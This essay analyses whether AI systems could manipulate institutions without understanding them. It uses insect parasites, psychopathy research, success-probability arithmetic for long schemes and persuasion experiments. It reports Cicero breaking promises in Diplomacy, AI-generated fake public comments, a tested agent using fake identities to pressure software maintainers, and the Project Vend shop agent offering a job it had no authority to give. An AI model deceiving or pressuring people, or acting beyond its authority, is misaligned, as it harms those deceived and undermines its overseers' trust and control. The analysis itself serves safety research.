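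Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, distinguishes predicting a particular event from modelling how events of that kind generally behave. Forecasters can't say to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build good models of how hurricanes behave in general. This distinction matters a great deal for manipulation. A fraudster who sends false invoices needs only a general model, because he can succeed by knowing that about one clerk in fifty pays without checking, even if he doesn't know which one. A plotter who needs a particular minister to resign next March has to predict what she and her colleagues will do, and whatever else happens before then.

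*Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), an earlier reply to a critic, accepts that machines can partly emulate a complex system, as a weather forecast does. A forecast of that quality would be enough for much manipulation. Their 2019 paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, went further and denied that a machine could emulate human conversation, which is hard to maintain now that interrogators have mistaken language models for people. The 2019 paper also stresses that promises and orders create obligations, which imitation alone doesn't do. But a forged order from the managing director can empty a bank account without creating any obligation, as long as the cashier believes it is real.

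Plans that depend on predicting people far ahead may still face a limit. In chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties grow exponentially, which is why detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, think that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable even to an extremely intelligent machine, and so make people harder to control over long periods.

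Readers of the post replied that control doesn't always need prediction. A good pinball player can't foresee the ball's whole path, but she keeps it where she can reach it. A manipulator could likewise say something, see how the person reacts and adjust. Another reader pointed out that this works only while contact lasts, so a stay in the countryside might break the influence. Targets can also resist. For example, an official who feels that someone is steering her can ask a colleague to read the correspondence.

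### Guests in the ants' nest

Some insects exploit societies without understanding anything about them. Larvae of the rove beetle *Atemeles pubicollis* live in the nests of wood ants, which feed and groom them as they do their own young. A larva begs by rearing up and touching a worker's mouthparts, much as an ant larva does, and its skin gives off a secretion to which the workers respond. The German biologist Bert Hölldobler reported in 1971 that the ants ignored larvae he had sealed completely in shellac, or took them to the rubbish heap, but carried them to the brood chamber if he left a single segment bare. The ants also carried scraps of filter paper there when he had soaked them in an extract of the secretion.

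Some ants also live as parasites on other ants. Torres and Tsutsui (2016) explain in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps* that chemicals on an ant's surface label it as a member of its nest, and that social parasites have broken this code. In *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*, Casacci, Barbero and colleagues (2021) studied a species with no workers of its own. Its queens live in other ants' colonies and deceive their hosts with chemicals and vibrations. The host workers rescue the parasite's pupae before their own.

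Even the parasite's side of the deception can be a response to a simple cue. Before a young *Polyrhachis lamellidens* queen invades a host colony, she rubs herself over one of its workers. Later she kills the host queen, and the workers serve her instead. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* reports that, in the laboratory, an ant's outer covering, or something like it, is enough to set off the rubbing.

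These insects show that a creature can exploit a society without any functional grasp of it. But their methods evolved by natural selection, through enormous numbers of failures over many generations. The ants also can't agree to change their code, the way a human office can issue new passes after discovering a forgery. The comparison is closest for institutions that check only a few signs and seldom change them.

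### Changing politics without a concept of politics

Software that ranks posts on social media is a more familiar case. In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that drew comments and shares. According to internal company research published by the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021, staff of one Polish political party estimated that the change had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. The ranking program had no concept of a party, a voter or a public. It predicted which posts people would react to, and politicians adapted to the resulting rankings.

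The program helped bring about this change in how an institution worked without needing any social concepts. But people had built the platform, chosen what it should maximise and given it an enormous audience. The program also did not steer Polish politics towards any particular result. Disrupting an institution is much easier than making it do something specific, and stories about software designed to capture attention mostly show disruption.

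### Do psychopaths understand the rules they break?

People high in psychopathy tend to lack guilt and empathy, and many of them deceive others skilfully. If they also fail to understand moral rules, it must be possible to manipulate people without understanding such rules.

In 1995, the British psychologist James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure hospitals distinguished acts that hurt someone, such as one child hitting another, from acts that only broke a convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but hitting would still be wrong. Surprisingly, the psychopaths said that the conventional offences would also be wrong even with permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to show they had learned the rules. The psychopaths were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's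 welfare.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl took up that suggestion in 2012 with 109 prisoners. They told the prisoners how many of the acts other people had judged wrong even without a rule against them, so the prisoners could no longer look good by calling everything wrong. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, although some separate traits and IQ did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

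The later study is larger and deals with an obvious flaw in the earlier one, so its cautious conclusion is more convincing. If psychopaths know which acts are wrong, their case suggests that someone can have a functional grasp of a rule, feel little of the guilt that usually goes with it, and still manipulate others. They would therefore not be examples of manipulation without understanding.

Psychopaths are still poor stand-ins for machines, because a psychopath has had a childhood, lives among people who assume he has ordinary feelings, and can go to prison. Clinicians also list a lack of realistic long-term goals among the traits of psychopathy. This fits the idea that shallow involvement with other people undermines long-term schemes, but impulsiveness explains it just as well.

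### What members no longer notice

Outsiders sometimes have an advantage because they don't know what insiders take for granted. In his 1944 essay *The Stranger*, the sociologist Alfred Schutz wrote that a newcomer has to question nearly everything that seems unquestionable to members of the group. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel later put his students in a similar position by telling them to haggle in shops over goods with a fixed price. Many dreaded it, and some gave up before they had spoken to anyone. Those who went on often found, to their surprise, that haggling could work, and planned to do it again. They had missed this opportunity before because they had never tested the rule that the price was fixed.

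A machine that didn't know people avoid haggling would try it. It might also search where no member of the institution has the patience to look, such as the interaction of two tax rules written thirty years apart. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that DeepMind's AlphaGo found new strategies for Go without knowing the rules or that it was applying a strategy. They say this works only where rules settle everything within narrow limits. Much of institutional life isn't like that, but filing deadlines and benefit formulas come fairly close.

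An example in The New Atlantis supports the same point, although Elkus uses it to show how people frustrate machines. Uber and Lyft drivers acted together to make the software that managed them raise fares. They didn't need to know how the software worked, only how it responded when many of them acted at once. If people can exploit a machine they understand so poorly, a machine might be able to exploit a government office it understands just as poorly.

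However, ignorance of an institution can also make it harder to manipulate. A member who leaves an opportunity alone may know that taking it would start a fight. A model that can't tell Algerian manners from Saudi ones might find a loophole in either country's rules but use it in a way that offends the official whose approval it needs.

### Two hundred attempts or one long plan

A simple calculation shows when such mistakes matter most. Suppose a manipulator sends a false invoice to 200 companies, and each has a 2% chance of paying. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one pays is

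1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

Now suppose another manipulator wants to take control of one company through a plan that needs 20 correct social judgements in a row. He has to know whom to flatter, when to threaten to leave, which director will keep a secret, and so on. If he is right 90% of the time, the chance that he gets through all of them is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The second manipulator understands people far better than the first, but he will probably fail. The table shows what happens if their understanding improves or gets worse. The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.

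| Plan | Chance at each step | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 200 attempts | 1% | 87% |
| | 2% | 98% |
| | 4% | over 99.9% |
| 20 correct judgements in a row | 80% | 1% |
| | 90% | 12% |
| | 95% | 36% |
| | 99% | 82% |

Misunderstanding an institution hampers long plans much more than attempts that anyone can easily repeat. A fraudster who sends 200 fake invoices is hardly hurt if each is half as likely to be paid, because a few payments are enough. A long plan needs every step to succeed, so lowering the chance of success at each step from 90% to 80% almost ruins it.

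Landgrebe and Smith describe a gamble with a similar structure, taken from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal probability. If a thousand people play one round each, their combined wealth grows by about 5%. But a gain and a loss multiply one person's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who stakes everything for 20 rounds typically ends with about 35% of what she had. Good average results over many separate attempts therefore don't show that a typical series of repeated attempts will end well.

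Independence makes the invoices look safer for the fraudster than they usually are. Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of making someone warn all the other companies, which ends the scheme. If p is the chance of success and a the chance that a failure raises the alarm, the chance of succeeding before the alarm is about

p / (p + (1 − p) × a) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

A modest chance that a failed attempt will raise an alarm reduces the manipulator's chance of success from 98% to 29%, so it helps if banks, courts and councils tell each other about failed attempts.

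The attempts may also share a flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every invoice lacks a reference number that all 200 companies check. If the number is missing, no company will pay; otherwise, each has a 4% chance of paying. The average chance per company is still 2%, but the chance that at least one pays is about 50%. Misunderstanding how companies work would have the same effect, because the manipulator would repeat the mistake in every attempt. Copies of one model would be especially likely to repeat each other's mistakes.

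Long plans can also succeed more often than the simple calculation suggests. A planner who notices a blunder may be able to apologise and try again. If he gets one more chance at each of the 20 judgements, and is again right 90% of the time, his success rate on each rises to 99% and the whole plan succeeds about 82% of the time. However, that assumes the other person hasn't realised what he is doing. A director who catches him in a lie won't give him a second chance, and she may tell the others. A planner can also get through the difficult parts of a long plan by making many attempts that take little effort. If he writes to 200 employees, he may find one who will hand over a password, and then he doesn't need to win over anybody else.

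### Damage that the manipulator does not notice

A manipulator's poor understanding of an institution may protect people, but it may also make the manipulator more destructive. In a passage that Landgrebe and Smith quote, the philosopher Shannon Vallor worries less about robot overlords than about software that isn't "smart enough to avoid wreaking havoc on complex human institutions".

A program that raises money for a charity could learn that people give more when a letter seems to come from a bereaved neighbour. Donations would go up, and they are the program's only measure of whether the letters work. But some recipients would discover the trick and stop opening letters of that kind, including one from a neighbour whose husband really has died. She isn't in the charity's records, so the program would never detect her disappointment.

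Ritual can be damaged in a similar way. A program used to increase attendance at a war memorial might do so by cutting the silence to twenty seconds and adding a prize draw. Much of the larger crowd would be there for the draw, and the widows might stay at home. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern extended Goodhart's point to measures in general, which stop being reliable once people aim at them, and a head count at a memorial is a clear example.

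*Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies* notes that ant colonies that host a parasite usually reproduce less well, because their workers have to raise the parasite's young. But a parasite that lives in a colony for years needs that colony to last, so natural selection works against parasites that ruin their hosts too quickly. Similarly, a swindler who lives in the town he cheats needs its shops and banks to work. A program whose task ends next month may have no such reason to limit the harm it does.

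Good functional grasp could also prevent this damage, if a system predicted that the letters would make people suspicious and its developers gave that prediction some weight. People who take part in a practice are also warned when others complain to them, avoid them or look hurt. They can still ignore these warnings, as people who make unwanted phone calls do, even though they know what a phone call is for. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, eight in ten Americans said that they generally didn't answer their mobile phones when an unknown number called, so a hospital ringing from a number that the patient doesn't recognise now often has to leave a message.

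## What have AI systems achieved in persuading and deceiving people?

A low success rate is enough for a fraudster who writes to 200 companies, but not for a plotter whose plan has 20 steps that must all work. Researchers have now measured well how AI systems do in a single conversation, where they often beat skilled people. There is less evidence about longer dealings, and in some of it people manipulate the AI system.

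### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set language models against five groups of people in a contest to change opinions on ten British policy questions. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person. After adjusting for starting opinions, the researchers calculated

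effect = average final rating − average final rating of people who had a neutral chat with an AI

| Persuaders | Who they were | Effect in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 such conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
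| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a single study, and the other figures pool three studies.

The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, coaching produced no clear improvement, and no debater's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

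In a further experiment, each listener received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more.

The paper is a preprint, and the researchers have released only 24 of the conversations, so outsiders can't check most of what the persuaders wrote. The setting also favoured the AI, which replied in under a second, while human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer. The listeners were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or a family doctor might do much better than a debating champion.

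The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

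### Many claims or a good model of the listener?

If language models persuade people by working out what each person cares about, their success is evidence of a functional grasp of people. If they instead give so many reasons for a policy that one is likely to appeal, their success mainly shows that they have a lot of information about policy.

Earlier work by the same group suggests that AI models are more persuasive when they make more factual claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Models told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences,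 did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring a model to the listener, for example by telling it their views and the reasons for them, added only 0.43 points on average.

In the later contest, the researchers slowed some of the models down and told them to write messages as short as the debaters'. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. At 0.3 points per claim, 25 fewer claims should have meant a drop of 7.5 points, but the drop was only 4.2, probably because extra claims add less when there are already many.

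However, the number of claims doesn't explain everything. Hackenburg and colleagues report that coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they ended up making between four and five. They therefore matched the slowed AI with fewer than half as many claims. Perhaps they were better at choosing claims or reading their listeners, but a statistical test for such a human advantage was inconclusive.

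Some results also suggest that models are more persuasive when they respond to the listener. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, though a conversation can also include more claims. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* describes a study of 900 people in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was 81% more likely to shift opinions when it tailored its arguments to the individual. The 2025 experiments were far larger and tried several methods of tailoring, so the small effect of tailoring they found deserves more weight.

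Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions under their own names. The instruction to supply information about the issue was among the most effective for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures, which it raised by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points. A combined instruction, which let the model choose its techniques as it went, did best at 23.7 points. The models changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while most of the signatures they gained came from existing supporters.

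The models could have achieved these results without understanding politics as a participant does. They may still have understood their listeners to some degree, since they had to follow objections and choose claims that answered them. But knowing whom they were talking to helped them little, which is surprising if they persuaded people mainly by understanding them as individuals.

A large volume of claims can also mislead people without anyone intending it. When the researchers told GPT-4o to supply information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Telling another model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of supplying more information. But listeners were poor at noticing them. In the later contest, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or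 made things up. Manipulation means bypassing someone's judgement, and this happens when a listener accepts a false statistic because ten more claims arrive before she can think about it.

### When saying everything backfires

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which a persuader who simply supplies more information will usually lose. In an invented example with the same structure, a woman who wants quiet and parking has to choose a plan for an empty site in her town. A plan gains one point for each of these it provides and loses one if it makes the area noisier. At first she knows only that a market would add parking. The persuader, who knows everything, wants her to choose a library.

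| What she knows | Library | Garden with parking | Market | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the market adds parking | 0 | 0 | 1 | Market |
| Also that the library is quiet and the market noisy | 1 | 0 | 0 | Library |
| Everything, including that the garden is quiet and has parking | 1 | 2 | 0 | Garden |

The persuader must reveal two particular facts and keep quiet about the garden. To do this reliably, he has to know what she wants and what she has already heard.

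In the first experiment, the listener was a program that always chose the best option given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but offered no other information. When persuaders could see its preferences and knowledge on the screen, OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. When persuaders had to ask about them, o3 succeeded in 6%, no better than chance, and people in 29%. People asked more questions than o3 and revealed about half as many facts.

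The result changed when people played the listener, with preferences assigned to them. When those preferences were hidden, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%. Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around what they think and want. Human listeners may volunteer what they care about, or respond to rhetoric that has no effect on a program.

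That conclusion needs some caution, partly because the task evidently confused many people. The researchers discarded 182 of 413 games because the listener had picked the wrong option for her assigned preferences before anyone had written to her. o3 may also have failed with the program because it had trouble planning several steps ahead or dealing with the program's stilted replies. o3 dates from April 2025, so newer models may ask better questions. Still, the experiment shows that a model can be bad at finding out what a listener wants and still be persuasive.

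### Negotiating in Diplomacy

Cicero, an older system that Meta published in 2022, depended much more on predicting other people. It plays the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. Over 40 online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

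Cicero negotiated using two programs that Meta's engineers had built separately. A planning program used the board position and the messages so far to predict what each player would do, and chose moves in response. A language model then wrote messages that fitted those plans, such as an offer to support a neighbour's attack. Cicero therefore had something like a functional grasp of alliances, within a game whose rules fixed every possible move.

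Meta said it had trained Cicero, its AI for the board game Diplomacy, to be largely honest. In 2024 Peter Park and colleagues disputed this, citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England. The same year, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero won mainly through strong strategy and that people were still better at deceiving and persuading, so its success was weak evidence of skill at handling people.

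### Comments on a gas appliance rule

Public bodies often have to invite comments before they change a rule, and outsiders can exploit this process. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's public health insurance. The federal website accepted them, and they made up more than half of the comments on the proposal before Weiss withdrew them. People can also submit fake comments in bulk without AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet rules were fake.

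In June 2025 the board of the agency that regulates air quality around Los Angeles considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report carried by Government Technology, a company called CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" campaigning platform, generated more than 20,000 comments against the proposal. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

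QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) quotes an agency spokesperson as saying that the number and nature of the comments had raised concerns about their authenticity. One email thanked the agency's own executive director for his "opposition". CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General* (2026) reports that staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written to the agency. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reports that 22 elected officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate this and another alleged campaign.

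Planning Magazine says the emails swayed the decision, while Government Technology says only that they may have. The vote was close enough that the emails could have changed the result, but nobody has shown how the members would have voted without them. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign, so a person chose the target and the aim. The software only had to produce messages that the agency would count as comments, and it didn't matter much if some were odd.

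AI agents have also tried to deceive people without anyone telling them to. Mint's *Why guardrails and constitutions aren't enough to stop rogue AI* reports that in the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that an agent being tested had used fake identities to pressure the maintainers of a software project, who did not give in.

None of the cases documented here involves an AI system steering an institution for months and adjusting its approach as officials caught on. Successful steering might be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened. The persuasion experiments can't supply the missing evidence, because they measured single conversations whose effects had mostly faded within a year.

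### The shopkeeper that gave things away

Running a shop is a better test of longer dealings, because the same customers come back and learn which tactics work. In its first phase, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, set prices and managed the stock. The shop lost money, and staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

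In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools, including records of what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss became rare. But an AI manager, added to impose discipline, approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The manager used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

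Staff still found ways to exploit the shop:

- An engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security officer, at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum.
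- During a vote on a name for the AI manager, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that everyone in the colleague's own department had voted for it, and Claudius believed this. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later tried the shopkeeper in their newsroom, where it "was quickly manipulated", according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). In April 2026 Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, opened a full-sized shop run by an agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human staff greet customers and fill the shelves. Early coverage focused more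 on Luna's poor stock decisions than on trickery, as the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests.

These failures have different causes. Few human shopkeepers have heard of the onion law, so that mistake shows only a gap in legal knowledge. The election looks much more like a failure of social understanding. One employee's word doesn't amount to a department's votes, and choosing a name for a manager doesn't give anyone the manager's job. Both mistakes are about what counts as what in an institution, and a functional grasp of elections should prevent them. The job offer is a similar mistake, because only someone with the authority to hire can offer a job.

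Anthropic suspects that many of the problems arose instead because it trained the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". A person can know that a customer is taking advantage of her and still give him the discount because she hates to refuse. If so, Claudius might have known what a valid vote is but failed to use that knowledge when a friendly colleague pressed it, much as models in the potemkin experiments could define a concept but then misapplied it.

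Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving the same model a written account of the election and asking whether the result was valid. If it answered yes, it would not have understood the vote. If it answered no, the problem would be its behavior under pressure, which developers might correct without teaching it anything new about people.
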